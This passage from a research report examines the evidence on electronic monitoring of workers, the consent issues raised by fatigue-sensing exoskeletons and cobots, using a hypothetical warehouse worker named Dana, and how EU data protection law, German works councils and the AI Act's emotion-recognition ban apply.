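| Job satisfaction | −0.10 | −0.13 | −0.31 | −0.10 |
| Performance | −0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | −0.02 |

The overall effects on stress and satisfaction are small but unlikely to be due to chance. If stress follows a bell curve and half the workers are monitored, a correlation of 0.11 means that the average monitored worker is more stressed than about 59% of unmonitored workers, compared with 50% if monitoring made no difference. With feedback, the figure rises to about 71%.

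Performance hardly changed under monitoring. Counterproductive behaviour, such as wasting an employer's time or materials, was slightly more common (0.09), although employers often introduce monitoring to prevent it.

The results behind these averages vary widely. Siegel and colleagues estimate that the true correlation between monitoring and stress has a standard deviation of 0.18 across studies. If the true correlations follow a bell curve, monitoring would be associated with lower stress in roughly a quarter of settings. Feedback may explain part of the variation, but studies with and without it could also differ in other ways, such as the type of job.

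The purpose of monitoring seems to affect people's attitudes more than their stress. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, Ravid, White and colleagues (2020) sorted studies by the reason employers or researchers gave for the monitoring. This was an early version of their analysis, with 73 groups of participants. Monitoring to judge performance correlated at −0.20 with attitudes to work, while monitoring for safety or record-keeping correlated at 0.05. But the correlations with stress were almost the same, at 0.15 and 0.16. Telling workers that sensors are there for safety may therefore make them more willing to accept the sensors without making them less stressed. The stress correlation for safety or record-keeping comes from only four studies, and the true value could plausibly be zero.

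The early version also found a small improvement in performance. The 2022 version, with more than 23,000 people, found no link between the level of monitoring and performance, according to Scientific American. It still found that monitoring of any type tended to increase stress. Ravid suggests that performance doesn't improve partly because people find ways around the system, such as tapping a key now and then while reading a book at lunch. A worker who tensed an arm to make a robot take over sooner would be doing something similar.

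More recent work mostly agrees. König (2024), in *Electronic Monitoring at Work*, reviewed several lines of research and also found no overall effect on performance and small links to strain and worse attitudes. He suggests the averages may be small because opposite effects cancel out. In contrast, *Effect of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Employees’ Job Performance* (Zhang, Sun and Jin, 2025), a survey of 223 employees in China, found better performance with monitoring, whether it aimed to develop skills or prevent misconduct. One survey of this size doesn't outweigh the meta-analyses, but it fits the idea that results depend on the setting.

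Factory workers are a closer comparison than office staff. Siegel, König and Jörg surveyed 365 blue-collar workers at 29 organisations in Germany for *An expanded view on electronic monitoring*. Workers who reported more kinds of monitoring reported more stress. The researchers expected the link to be weaker where monitoring seemed supportive, where team leaders consulted their staff, or where the works council, an elected body that represents employees, had more influence. They found no sign of these effects. The survey can't show that monitoring caused the stress, since employers may monitor stressful jobs more closely. With so few organisations, it could also have missed a modest benefit from a strong works council.

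Who sees the data may matter more. FAU's *How social context can change perceptions of electronic performance monitoring* (2025), a news item from a German university, describes an experiment in which 886 people responded to workplace scenarios. When managers could see the data, participants felt a greater invasion of privacy, worried more about being judged and were less willing to accept monitoring. The workplaces were imagined, but the results suggest that workers could find a robot easier to accept if its fatigue estimate never left the machine.

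### Drowsiness alerts in trucks

In trucking, however, the best results came when managers did receive the data. Seeing Machines' *Importance of real time in cab and external feedback in managing fatigue* (2025) promotes a study of an Australian freight company that fitted its trucks with cameras between 2011 and 2015. Each camera tracked the driver's eyelids and head. If the eyes appeared closed for at least 1.5 seconds, someone at the vendor's monitoring centre watched a three-second video to check for fatigue.

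The company used the system in three ways, one after another:

1. At first, the cameras recorded fatigue events but warned nobody.
2. Then the driver got an immediate warning, with a voice or tone and four seconds of vibration in the seat.
3. Finally, the monitoring centre also told the company's dispatchers, who could talk to the driver, recommend a break or send a replacement.

During the silent period, the average event lasted 2.5 seconds, in which the truck travelled about 37 metres. Warnings to the driver reduced the rate of events by 66%, and adding the calls to the company brought the reduction to 94%. Events also came later in the trip. An earlier study, *Real-time feedback reduces the incidence of fatigue events in heavy vehicle fleets* (Lenné and Fitzharris, 2016), followed 49 trucks at three South African companies and found a 93% reduction with the same technology.

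These effects are much larger than any in the meta-analyses, and they were similar among the 16 Australian trucks that took part in all three periods. But the trucks had no comparison group over the same years, so other changes at the company could account for some of the improvement. The company already had driver education, speed management and satellite tracking, and one with a weaker safety programme might not do as well. The researchers did not measure crashes.

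The researchers also didn't know what dispatchers did after an alert. If dispatchers sent tired drivers to rest, the calls made the work safer. If drivers feared the calls, some may have slept more before a shift, while others may have tried to avoid the camera. Certain sunglasses block the infrared light it uses, and the system discards images in which it can't track the eyelids. The data didn't include drivers' names, so the researchers couldn't check whether the same people became less drowsy or the company had changed who drove. They didn't measure stress either, so the study can't show whether the extra safety came with the kind of anxiety people reported in the scenario experiment.

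The results also don't apply to every drowsiness detector. In the tests that NRMA describes, a system built into Subaru cars caught only about 10% of severe impairment events and had a false alarm rate of 33%.

Employers and drivers who use fatigue-detection technology are enthusiastic about it. Higginson, Dawson and Sprajcer (2019), in *Fatigue/Distraction Detection Technology Use in the Australian Road Freight Transport Sector*, interviewed nearly 80 people at 12 freight and bus companies, including drivers, owners and schedulers. Almost all believed the devices would greatly reduce fatigue and distraction at the wheel. The companies had volunteered and already used or planned around such technology, so they were likely to be more positive than the industry as a whole.

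Most drivers still preferred devices that send an alert when something happens over devices that monitor them continuously. A camera has to monitor the eyes all the time to detect when they close, so the difference is in what information leaves the cab. According to NHVR, Australia's heavy-vehicle regulator, most systems notify both the driver and the company, and some record continuously.

The people Higginson and colleagues interviewed also wanted drivers to have a legal "authority to stop" that nobody could challenge when they felt too tired to continue. Companies would also have the power to order a driver to stop, so either side could act on a danger the other had missed. Without the driver's authority, a company could use a camera record that showed no signs of fatigue as a reason to keep an exhausted person on the road.

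### Pace monitoring in warehouses

Warehouse monitoring usually measures output. Amazon measured how many items a worker picked per hour, and managers could discipline people for working too slowly.

The dispute between Amazon and the Senate HELP Committee is about whether a faster pace causes injuries, so it can't show what monitoring adds. Using a scanner to count each worker's items makes an individual quota much easier to enforce, though the counting itself causes no physical strain. To separate the effect of monitoring from that of the quota, researchers would need to compare warehouses that had the same quota but tracked either each worker or only the team. If injuries were equally common in both, the quota would be the problem. If they were more common with individual tracking, workers might be skipping breaks or taking risks to keep their own counts up.

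People interviewed for GAO's *Digital Surveillance* described ways this could happen. One researcher said that older workers who need frequent breaks for their health may skip them so that the software doesn't flag them as unproductive. Others pointed out that a company may set its target from the output of a group with few older, female or disabled workers. A trade association representative added that the software doesn't detect why someone has slowed down. A fatigue estimate could supply one reason, and in that respect a robot that measured fatigue might be fairer than a scanner that only counted boxes. But it would still miss other reasons, such as a jammed conveyor or a colleague who needed help.

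Monitoring and control often come together in what researchers call algorithmic management, in which software assigns tasks, sets the pace or evaluates workers. Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani (2026) analysed a survey of workers in all 27 European Union countries and found that algorithmic management was associated with less autonomy, less ability to take breaks and more stress. The links to reduced discretion and more intense work were strongest where software directed how people did their tasks or how fast they worked.

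A fatigue-adaptive robot can do both. Unlike ordinary pace-setting software, it is supposed to slow down when a person tires, which might make the work less intense. It would not necessarily restore autonomy, because a worker who wants to finish early may resent being slowed down as much as being sped up. The survey shows an association, which may arise partly because jobs with little autonomy are easier for software to manage.

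### From safety to other uses

Seven of the 11 organisations that GAO interviewed in 2025 warned that employers could use data from monitoring tools for a purpose other than the original one, which is known as function creep. The security industry's trade associations said that most of the tools were designed for safety and security and might measure productivity poorly. In 2024, GAO had found no evidence that companies were using data from wearables to punish workers.

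Amazon's Project Soteria is a documented case of a safety project that took on a productivity goal. It shows how easily the same injury and output data can be used for a new purpose, but it does not show that workers had to pick faster as a result.

The Australian freight company also came to use its cameras for more than immediate warnings. It used the alerts to counsel individual drivers and to adjust crews and rosters. This can be good safety management, and a driver who is often drowsy at 4 a.m. may be glad of a different shift. But a new roster can also mean fewer paid hours, so a safety measure can reduce a driver's income without any formal punishment.

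A device can also collect sensitive information that has little to do with its main purpose. Companies told Higginson and colleagues that their systems detected about four distracted drivers for every tired one. A driver who accepted a camera as protection against falling asleep might be disciplined mostly for looking at a phone. The safety case for detecting phone use is strong, but it is not the use the driver agreed to, and an employer should explain it before switching the camera on.

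The same companies and drivers wanted more flexible rules on rest breaks and shifts for firms that used the technology well. The request is reasonable, because fixed rules can make alert drivers stop and let tired ones continue. But a company could use that flexibility to turn a safety gain into longer or less regular hours, much as a warehouse could raise its quota after buying exoskeletons. Drivers would then rely on the detector to catch the extra fatigue.

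### Monitoring by a machine that acts on the body

Monitoring had the clearest benefit in trucks, where it detected a specific danger and alerted someone who could remove it. Harm was more likely where software set the pace of work or workers didn't know what would happen to their data. These patterns probably also apply to fatigue-adaptive machines, with some important differences.

The case for telling a manager is weaker for a cobot than for a drowsiness alarm, because a cobot can relieve a tired shoulder by itself. It might therefore provide much of the benefit without sending the fatigue estimate to anyone. A sleepy truck driver with a delivery deadline still needs someone who can move the deadline or send a replacement. A worker using a cobot would need a manager to arrange a longer break or a different job, but the machine could pass on that request without the muscle readings.

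Readings kept inside the machine would still be only partly private. When the sawing arm stops following and starts to drive the stroke, anyone nearby can see that the worker's fatigue estimate has reached the trigger level. Each switch also gives the worker a kind of feedback. Feedback was associated with more stress in the meta-analysis, but nobody knows whether people would find a robot's help as stressful as a message about their performance, and they might find it a relief.

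Mistakes by a robot that adapts to fatigue are also harder to catch than those of a driver-monitoring system, and they can do more damage. In the trucking study, a trained person could check a short video for closed eyes before calling the company. Nobody can see from a video whether a shoulder muscle has lost strength, so a robot's fatigue estimate would reach a manager without a comparable check. A false alarm exposes a driver to a few seconds of noise and vibration, but a robot that takes over by mistake changes the force on a tool in someone's hands. An "authority to stop" would therefore have to let workers refuse the robot's help and carry on, or stop working even if the robot estimated that they weren't tired.

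## Can a worker freely agree to be sensed and assisted?

A worker can freely agree to use a fatigue-adaptive machine, but a signed form is weak evidence that they have. To agree freely, the worker has to understand what the machine does, be able to refuse it without serious consequences, know what the data is for, and be free to stop later. Most of the evidence on these conditions comes from wearable sensors, simpler exoskeletons and interviews about imagined devices, because few people have had to decide whether to wear an exoskeleton that senses fatigue.

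Suppose a warehouse offers Dana, who stacks boxes there, a powered back exoskeleton. Electrodes on her back measure her muscle activity, and a strap around her chest measures her heart rate. The exoskeleton uses both to estimate her fatigue, and its motors give more support when she tires. Her supervisor hands her a one-page form and asks her to sign it before the shift starts.

### What one signature can cover

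The form has a single line for a signature, but Dana would be agreeing to three things:

| What she agrees to | In this case | Why she might refuse only this part |
|---|---|---|
| Being measured | Electrodes and a chest strap record signals from her body | She would like the support, but wants to set it with a dial |
| Having her tiredness or health inferred | Software calculates how tired she is | She accepts electrodes that time the motors, but doesn't want a score of her stamina |
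| Having a machine act on her body | Motors push against her chest and thighs | She would like to see her own fatigue estimate and decide for herself when to rest |

A device can do one of these things without the others. A spring exoskeleton acts on the body but measures nothing, and the squatting support described earlier reads EMG without estimating fatigue.

Firefighters already make distinctions like these. *Ethical Use of Wearable Device Data in Occupational Settings*, by Topazian, Wec and colleagues, reports on interviews and focus groups with 65 people in the US fire service. About half were firefighters or local union leaders, and the rest were department or national leaders. Roughly half of the firefighters said they would opt in to a fitness watch, mostly to guide decisions about their own health. But three of the four focus groups opposed wearing a sensor vest on emergency calls,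 where a commander could use a high heart rate to order someone out of a building. The firefighters may have been objecting partly to the compulsion, because the researchers had described the watch as voluntary and the vest as mandatory. An exoskeleton's motor also acts directly on the wearer, while a firefighter can ignore an order, as one said they would.

Researchers sometimes miss the physical side of consent. *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites work by Lintvedt showing that research on human–robot interaction confuses informational privacy, which concerns who knows what about Dana, with physical privacy, which concerns what touches or moves her. Even if the exoskeleton deleted every reading immediately, it could still press on her hips in a way she hated.

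Agreement to physical help may also need to be more specific than yes or no. In *SRL Proxemics* (2026), a study of wearable extra robotic limbs, participants set different rules for different parts of the body. They were comfortable with a robot hand that moved fairly independently, but near sensitive areas they wanted to control the limb themselves or confirm each movement. Dana might accept a motor at her hips but refuse a plate that tightens across her chest.

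### Understanding

*Wearable Sensors*, a 2017 ethical framework by Morley, DeBord and Hoover from the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), says that employers have to explain a monitoring programme clearly and that employees have to actually understand it. The warehouse could check this by asking Dana to explain in her own words what happens when her fatigue estimate is high and who can see it. She should also know that the exoskeleton may add support when she is fresh or fail to add it when she is tired, and that nobody has shown that adapting to fatigue prevents injuries. A form that says the suit "monitors fatigue to keep you safe" omits this information.

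People may also need time to work out what they think. *Ethics and Privacy Considerations Before Deploying Sensor Technologies for Exposure Assessment* (le Feber, Jadoenathmisier and colleagues, 2020) describes a workshop at which 32 Dutch employers, employees, union representatives, specialists and officials discussed sensors that track workers' exposure to chemicals. Discussion left participants less firmly for or against each use, because it raised issues they hadn't considered. Dana's signature, given two minutes before a shift, may record an opinion that a short conversation would change.

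Telling workers what data will be collected can sometimes settle their worries. *Lessons Learned on the Use of Wearables in Tracking Health Indicators* reports that when researchers offered Fitbit wristbands to farmworkers in North Carolina, 11 of them (41%) were concerned about location tracking. The researchers reassured everyone by explaining that they would not use GPS or download location data. But Dana might reasonably trust the same promise less if it came from a company that also sets her hours.

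### The cost of refusing

Dana can't choose freely if refusing means lower pay or worse shifts. An employer can create the same pressure with a bonus. An extra dollar an hour for wearing the exoskeleton would add about $2,000 a year to full-time pay. Someone who could do without the money might see it as fair payment for a nuisance, but the bonus is much harder to turn down for someone who needs it for rent, or if the warehouse funds it by holding down everyone's basic wage.

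Morley and colleagues recommend that employers consider an opt-in process. They also ask whether taking or keeping a job implies consent, but leave the question open. They describe voluntariness as a key feature of consent. By that standard, coming to work doesn't seem to count as agreeing to wear electrodes. In most manufacturing plants, someone other than the wearer chooses the device, according to Mississippi State University's *Study provides insights to reduce hesitancy in adopting wearables in workplace*.

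Refusing can also suggest an illness. Suppose that 10 of 100 workers have a heart condition. Half of those 10 refuse the chest strap for fear of what it might show, and 9 of the other 90 refuse because it is uncomfortable. Of the 14 people who refuse, 5 have a heart condition, so a manager who knew these rates could raise the estimated chance that any one of them has the condition from 10% to 36%. If half of the healthy workers also refused, the estimate would stay at 10%. Dana's privacy therefore depends partly on how many of her colleagues refuse for ordinary reasons.

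Accepting the device carries a social risk too. *Ethical and Social Risks of Exoskeleton in the Construction Industry* (Tomori, Rudraraju and colleagues, 2026) reports that people may see exoskeleton users as weak or dependent on machines. So although refusing the device could make Dana look ill, she could also look frail if she accepts it.

Colleagues can put pressure on a worker even when no one threatens a penalty. *Ethics in Design and Implementation of Technologies for Workplace Health Promotion* (Roossien, de Jong and colleagues, 2021) describes a Dutch project that gave activity trackers to healthcare workers who volunteered. Only the researchers and the participants could see the data. One worker, who was keen to get fitter, was waiting for a lift when a senior colleague remarked that everyone else was taking the stairs. She said it felt "terrible", and she began to wonder whether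 the project was really about her health or about control and saving money.

Overall, the trackers did not significantly increase the workers' sense of autonomy and may have reduced it under some conditions, especially for less healthy people. People who had already used their own tracker experienced the same decline as first-time users. Roossien and colleagues take this as a sign that the relationship with the employer, not the tracker, caused the decline. That is plausible, though the built-in goal of 10,000 steps a day may have contributed, since some participants felt it imposed someone else's standard on them.

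### A purpose that stays the same

"Safety" is too broad a purpose to agree to, because it could cover anything from adjusting a motor to moving Dana to another job. "To set the exoskeleton's support during this shift" is specific enough for her to judge. Morley and colleagues say that an employer should also describe any future disclosure of the data and the reason for it.

Software can change after she signs. An update might use the same heartbeat recording to estimate stress. If the exoskeleton used the sawing arm's fatigue equations, an engineer who lowered the trigger level from 0.7 to 0.3 would make the motors start assisting in less than a third of the time.

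A reasonable rule would be for the warehouse to ask for Dana's consent again whenever an update changes what the device records, what the software infers, what the motors do or who receives the data. Repairs that change none of these don't need a new signature. If Dana says no, she should be able to keep the old version or stop using the device.

Workers and employers seem to care about what happens to data from body sensors. *Wearable Biosensors in the Workplace* (2022) reports a survey with 344 responses from workers and employers in British Columbia. More than 75% said it was extremely important for employers to explain how they would use the information and who would have access to it, and 82% opposed transferring a worker's data to a new employer. But 95% said their workplace did not use body sensors, so the answers mostly reflect what people expect to want.

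### Changing one's mind

Dana may want to pause the help or leave the programme for good. To pause it, she needs a control she can reach while holding a box. The motors should reduce their support gradually, because losing it suddenly in the middle of a lift could hurt her back.

Giving up an exoskeleton for good becomes harder once the warehouse has designed the job around it. Suppose the standard box weighs 15 kilograms when Dana agrees to wear one, and the warehouse later raises the weight to 20 because the exoskeletons make lifting easier. If she takes hers off, she has to lift a third more than she did before she wore it. A higher quota would have the same effect. She is free to withdraw only if the warehouse keeps some work that a person can safely do without the exoskeleton.

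If Dana withdraws her data, the warehouse can delete her recordings, but this won't undo any software training the manufacturer has already done with them. She needs to know this before she agrees, and the manufacturer should ask for permission to train on her data separately from permission to run the device.

### Health conditions in the data

A chest strap that can estimate exertion might also pick up an irregular heartbeat, and a higher resting heart rate could be an early sign of pregnancy. Dana may not have agreed to reveal either. Some firefighters told Topazian and colleagues that a sensor might uncover a health problem that would cost them their job. One said they would "rather not even know" than have the department find "some little illness".

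In the British Columbia survey, 69% said that a workplace should definitely tell a worker if a sensor detected a possible medical condition, and another 15% said it probably should. This is strong support for telling the worker, but not for letting the employer find out first. The exoskeleton could show the message only to Dana and suggest that she see a doctor. She should also decide in advance whether she wants such messages, because a device built to estimate fatigue may be poor at detecting disease and could frighten her for no reason.

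The designer can avoid much of the problem by having the software calculate the fatigue estimate and immediately discard the heartbeat recording, so that nobody can later search old recordings for illnesses. But a real warning sign might then go unnoticed, and only some workers would accept that risk.

### What workers say they would accept

Workers seem most willing to wear sensors when the purpose is safety, according to a survey of 1,273 employed adults in *Employee acceptance of wearable technology in the workplace* (Jacobs, Hettinger and colleagues, 2019). Respondents who reported good experiences with wearables also tended to say that their employer had involved them in choosing the device and told them enough about how the data would be used. Involvement may have improved those experiences, but employers who consult their workers may also treat them better in other ways, which could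 explain the same result.

*Barriers to the Adoption of Wearable Sensors in the Workplace* (Schall, Sesek and Cavuoto, 2018) reports a survey of 952 safety professionals, in which 53.5% favoured using wearables to track risks at their workplace and another 27.3% said they might be interested. Their most common concern was employees' privacy, and 23 of them used the phrase "big brother". Only about 3% of the people who received the invitation gave a usable response, so those with strong views may be over-represented.

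None of these surveys covered an exoskeleton that adapts to fatigue, and willingness in a survey is not consent. If 80% of Dana's colleagues are happy to wear the device, it may be a sensible purchase, but they can't consent for her.

There is less research on exoskeletons themselves. Tomori and colleagues reviewed 46 studies of the devices' ethical and social risks, of which only one was about construction and only seven were surveys or interviews. They warn that workers may feel obliged to wear exoskeletons and that employers may require them for financial reasons. These warnings are sensible, but they rest more on argument than on evidence of how often either happens.

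### The case for individual consent

On one view, an employer needs only the individual worker's informed agreement. Workers differ in what they want, as the firefighters' split over the fitness watch suggests. If Dana has a sore back and doesn't mind electrodes, a ban that protected her more private colleagues would deprive her of help. She also already accepts heavy lifting because she needs the wages. If that agreement is valid, it seems strange to say she can't agree to a device that makes the lifting easier.

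One reply is that her agreement to the lifting may not be entirely free either, which is why safety law limits what employers can ask even of willing workers. Another is that one worker's choice can affect everyone else's. If managers can see the fatigue estimates, the fittest workers have a reason to volunteer, because low estimates make them look good. Managers may then suspect that those who haven't volunteered tire more easily, which gives the next-fittest workers a reason to join. This can continue until only a few people are holding out and everyone assumes they tire the most easily, so the volunteers' individually sensible choices have made it harder for others to refuse.

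Supporters of individual consent can answer that the employer should hide the readings from managers, which would remove the fittest workers' reason to volunteer. That is a good answer, but the healthcare project shows that some pressure remains even when the data is hidden.

### The case for collective limits

Others argue that the imbalance of power at work makes one person's consent too weak to rely on. Dana can't negotiate the trigger level or inspect the manufacturer's software, but a union or works council could hire someone who can. It could also obtain rules that cover everyone, so no one has to stand out by objecting. Participants at the Dutch workshop thought even intrusive sensors might be acceptable if well-informed employees agreed voluntarily. But they questioned whether employees were independent enough and knew enough to give that kind of consent, and they wanted the works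 council involved.

Some protections may need to be ones that workers can't waive. A worker can't agree to be paid less than the minimum wage, because employers could then pressure everyone to agree. A rule against using fatigue estimates for discipline could work the same way, as could a rule about who pays if a wrong estimate leads to an injury. Morley and colleagues say employers should settle the question of who pays.

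Collective agreement also has weaknesses. Many workers have no union, and a majority can accept something that a minority strongly dislikes. Topazian and colleagues note that some firefighters' union contracts in Maryland and Virginia contain nothing about data privacy, while others authorise general surveillance for health and safety. In the German factory survey described earlier, the link between monitoring and stress was not noticeably weaker where the works council had more influence.

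A union also can't consent to a motor pushing on Dana's body. In the most convincing version of this position, collective rules set minimum protections and each worker can still say no, as in the basketball players' agreement. For an ordinary warehouse, this seems better than relying on collective or individual consent alone.

### The case for monitoring without consent

The strongest reason to monitor someone who hasn't agreed is serious danger, especially to other people. Firefighters can overheat and become confused or lose consciousness, and people differ so much in how they cope with heat that a general time limit doesn't protect everyone. Roossien and colleagues worked with a Dutch fire department on an in-ear thermometer to monitor firefighters for overheating. Firefighters can't safely watch their own readings while fighting a fire, so a captain would have to watch them. Several of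 the US leaders in the study by Topazian and colleagues strongly supported live monitoring, and one pointed out that other firefighters can die trying to recover a colleague.

Employers already require some sensors. A miner who refused a gas meter, for example, might put a whole crew at risk. But an EMG electrode is different because it measures the worker rather than the air. The firefighters saw a similar difference. Almost all supported sensors that recorded their exposure to hazards, partly because the records could help them claim compensation if they later became ill, and several said this information was less personal.

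Even in the firefighting case, Roossien and colleagues would ideally let the firefighter choose whether to share the data. They suggest showing the captain only a traffic light, with green for safe, orange for caution and red for immediate withdrawal. The captain needs to know whether to call someone back, but not their temperature. The light could also warn of other dangers, such as a nearly empty oxygen tank, so red would not necessarily reveal anything about the firefighter's body.

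The NIOSH framework provides a way to judge whether the danger is great enough. Morley and colleagues say that monitoring should bring a benefit, use the least intrusive means that will work, and avoid or reduce harm. Compulsory fatigue sensing in Dana's warehouse would do badly on the first two. Nobody has shown that it prevents back injuries, and a lift table or rearranged shelves could reduce the strain without recording anything from her body. The case for compulsory sensing would be stronger for a worker whose collapse could drop a heavy load on other people, but only if the fatigue estimate could reliably predict the collapse.

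A short study might provide much of the benefit with less intrusion. Participants in the Dutch workshop thought wearing sensors every day was very intrusive but could accept it for a short period with a clear purpose. The warehouse could ask volunteers to wear sensors for two weeks, find out which tasks tire people most, and redesign those tasks for everyone. Dana would benefit even if she had refused to take part.

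A duty to keep people safe may justify a warning or an order to stop work more easily than it justifies physical assistance. If Dana's exhaustion put others in danger, the warehouse could tell her to put the box down, but it would need a further reason to make her wear a motor so that she could continue. *Neuroethical considerations and attitudes about neurostimulation as a fatigue countermeasure* reports a related worry among some emergency responders, who feared that devices that stimulate the brain or nerves to fight fatigue could push people to unhealthy limits.

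### Designs that make consent easier to give and refuse

**Processing on the device** means that the exoskeleton estimates fatigue itself and sends nothing to the company. This prevents many later uses of the data, but Dana is still being measured. She can't see whether the device has a hidden connection, so an independent test would help. The device should also adjust its support quietly, because people nearby could learn from an alarm that she is tired.

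**No supervisor access** has to cover group figures too, because they can reveal an individual's estimate. In the survey by Schall and colleagues, 58.3% of safety professionals were interested in a dashboard of physical risks for a group or department. If a live display shows an average fatigue estimate of 40 out of 100 for a five-person team, and the average drops to 30 when Dana leaves for lunch, a supervisor can work out her estimate. As long as the other four estimates haven't changed, hers was 5 × 40 − 4 × 30 = 80. Weekly averages for large groups would make this calculation much harder.

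Deleting Dana's data at the end of each shift would still let the company keep a record of motor faults for maintenance. She could save a private copy in case she needs it for an injury claim, provided that the employer can't demand it. This control may also encourage people to keep using a device. *Wearable device-based interventions in heat-exposed outdoor workers*, a review, reports that long-term use of sensors increases when workers find the feedback positive and can decide whether to share the data.

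A manual mode lets Dana set the support with a dial, without wearing the electrodes or chest strap. She can then agree to physical help without also agreeing to measurement and inference. The exoskeleton could time its support from the angle of her hips, which still requires a sensor but reveals much less about her health. The manual mode should offer the full range of support. If the strongest setting worked only with the electrodes on, a worker with a bad back would have little real choice about wearing them.

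All of these controls must be easy to use. Roossien and colleagues describe smart glasses that healthcare workers use to send colleagues images of patients for a second opinion. The designers required users to agree to the terms on a tiny screen. Some staff found this too difficult, so they had a colleague set up the glasses beforehand or used WhatsApp instead, which created new privacy risks. A worker in gloves at the start of a busy shift could likewise tap through a consent screen without reading it, so the warehouse should ask at a quieter time and save the answers on the device.

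Offering an equal job without the device matters most for making consent voluntary, and is probably the hardest measure to provide. Equal means the same pay, hours and chance of promotion, with loads that are safe to lift unaided. A large warehouse could keep some stations with lift tables. A small one might have only one kind of job and would have to make it safe for people without exoskeletons. Every few months, the employer and the workers' representatives could compare the pay and shifts of people who accepted the device with those of people who refused, using totals that don't identify anyone. If those who refused kept ending up on the night shift, the choice would not be free, even if the consent form said it was.

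## What does the law require, and where does consent count?

Suppose Dana's warehouse stops asking for her signature and makes the powered exoskeleton compulsory, along with its electrodes and chest strap. In the EU and the UK, a consent form would probably do little to make the recordings lawful, because regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse. US disability law restricts compulsory medical tests at work even if the worker signed a form, but some American states accept a signature that the employer required for the job. Legislators did not write these rules with fatigue-adaptive machines in mind, so applying them to Dana's case takes some interpretation.

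### Consent under EU data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires an employer to have a legal ground for using personal data. Consent is one such ground, but it must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and as easy to withdraw as to give. A recital, an explanatory note that guides how courts read an EU law, advises against relying on consent where one side has much more power than the other.

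The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, applied this to work in its 2020 guidelines on consent. It considers employees unlikely to feel able to refuse, so employers should not rely on consent for most uses of employees' data. They can rely on it when refusing has no bad consequences. In the Board's example, a film crew records in part of an office, and anyone who doesn't want to appear can work at an equivalent desk elsewhere. A compulsory exoskeleton clearly fails this test. A voluntary one comes closer if workers who decline it get an equal job, although the filming is temporary and the exoskeleton would be in use every shift.

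In 2017, the Board's predecessor considered a more similar case, in which an employer gives its staff fitness trackers that record heartbeats and sleep. The regulators concluded that only the employee should see the readings. Consent would not entitle the employer to see them, and hiring another company to supply only group summaries would not solve the problem.

### Health data and the other legal grounds

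The GDPR has stricter rules for health data, which includes information about a person's physiological state. Dana's heart rate almost certainly qualifies, and a fatigue estimate probably does too. An EMG signal that the exoskeleton uses to time a motor and discards milliseconds later is harder to classify, but a cautious employer would treat it the same way. Biometric data also gets extra protection, but only when someone uses it to identify a person, as with a fingerprint time clock. The exoskeleton doesn't need to identify Dana from her muscle signals, so the health rules matter more.

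To use health data, the warehouse needs both an ordinary legal ground and an exception to the general ban on using such data. It has several ordinary grounds to choose from besides consent:

- It could argue that it needs the readings to carry out Dana's employment contract. This is weak, because people stack boxes without them.
- It could point to its legal duty to protect workers. That duty is real, but it does not specifically call for recording heart rates.
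- It could rely on its legitimate interest in preventing injuries, if the recording is necessary and Dana's interests do not outweigh it.

The exceptions for health data are narrower. One is explicit consent, which has the same problem as before. Another covers duties and rights under employment law, where national law or a collective agreement authorises the use and provides safeguards. A third covers occupational medicine, including assessments of fitness for work, but the person responsible for the data must have a professional duty of secrecy. A company doctor might therefore be allowed to see Dana's readings when her supervisor is not.

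In each case, the employer has to show that it needs the data. This is difficult if a hip-angle sensor could time the motor instead, or a lift table could remove much of the bending. The lack of evidence that adapting to fatigue prevents injuries also weakens the employer's legal case.

Keeping the estimate inside the exoskeleton would help, but the GDPR would probably still apply to the warehouse, because the warehouse would decide why and how the device used Dana's data. The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects on a person. Automatically ending Dana's paid shift whenever her estimate reached a limit might count as such a decision, but having a motor add a little support is unlikely to.

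### A German works council

If the warehouse is in Germany and has a works council, the employer must negotiate with the council before introducing the exoskeleton. Section 87 of the Works Constitution Act gives the council a say over technical devices that monitor employees' behaviour or performance. German labour courts apply this to any device capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends, although the statute refers to devices designed for it. An exoskeleton that logged Dana's fatigue would very likely qualify. One that deleted each reading immediately might not, but the council also has a say over workplace rules on health protection.

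This right is stronger than a right to be consulted. If the two sides can't agree, the decision goes to a conciliation board with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair. The council could use this right to negotiate over the trigger level, access to the data and alternative jobs. Since 2021, it has also been easier for a council to bring in an outside expert when the employer introduces AI.

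But the council can't sign away Dana's data protection rights. In December 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a German works agreement that covered employee data in personnel software. It held that such agreements must meet the GDPR's general requirements, including necessity, and that courts can check whether they do. An agreement to record heart rates could therefore fail for the same reasons as Dana's own consent. Many German workplaces also have no works council, because one exists only if employees elect it.

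### Fatigue and the ban on emotion recognition

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI that infers people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. According to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*, the ban applies to employers who use these systems as well as companies that supply them.

The Act's ban does not appear to cover a chest strap that estimates how tired Dana is. ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 18 Emotion recognition system* excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue from emotion recognition, and gives the example of a system that detects fatigue in professional pilots or drivers to prevent accidents.

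The recital does not distinguish between muscular, mental and perceived fatigue. Many of the learned models described earlier predict how tired people say they are. Those ratings depend partly on feelings, but the models' output would probably still count as fatigue. An update that used the same heartbeat recording to judge whether Dana was angry or dissatisfied would be different, because the recital lists anger and satisfaction as emotions.

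The warehouse couldn't easily defend such an update as a safety measure. *Recital 44* limits the exception to systems supplied strictly for medical or safety reasons. *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Lewis Silkin, reports that the European Commission reads this narrowly, so the ban still covers a system meant to detect burnout or depression at work. Dana's consent would make no difference. By contrast, a new ban on AI-generated intimate images, which took effect on 2 December 2026, makes an exception for freely given consent.

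The Act's rules on emotion recognition could also apply to machines that predict what a worker is about to do. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring "emotions or intentions" from biometric data, and the definition of biometric data in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 3* includes physiological characteristics. Under a literal reading, a cobot that uses EMG to guess where someone wants to move a panel could be an emotion recognition system. Legislators probably didn't intend this, because the recital's examples are all emotions and the workplace ban covers only emotions. But if the cobot did count as one, its users would have transparency duties, which have applied to permitted emotion recognition systems since 2 August 2026, according to the law firm VdA.

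### When a fatigue estimate becomes worker management

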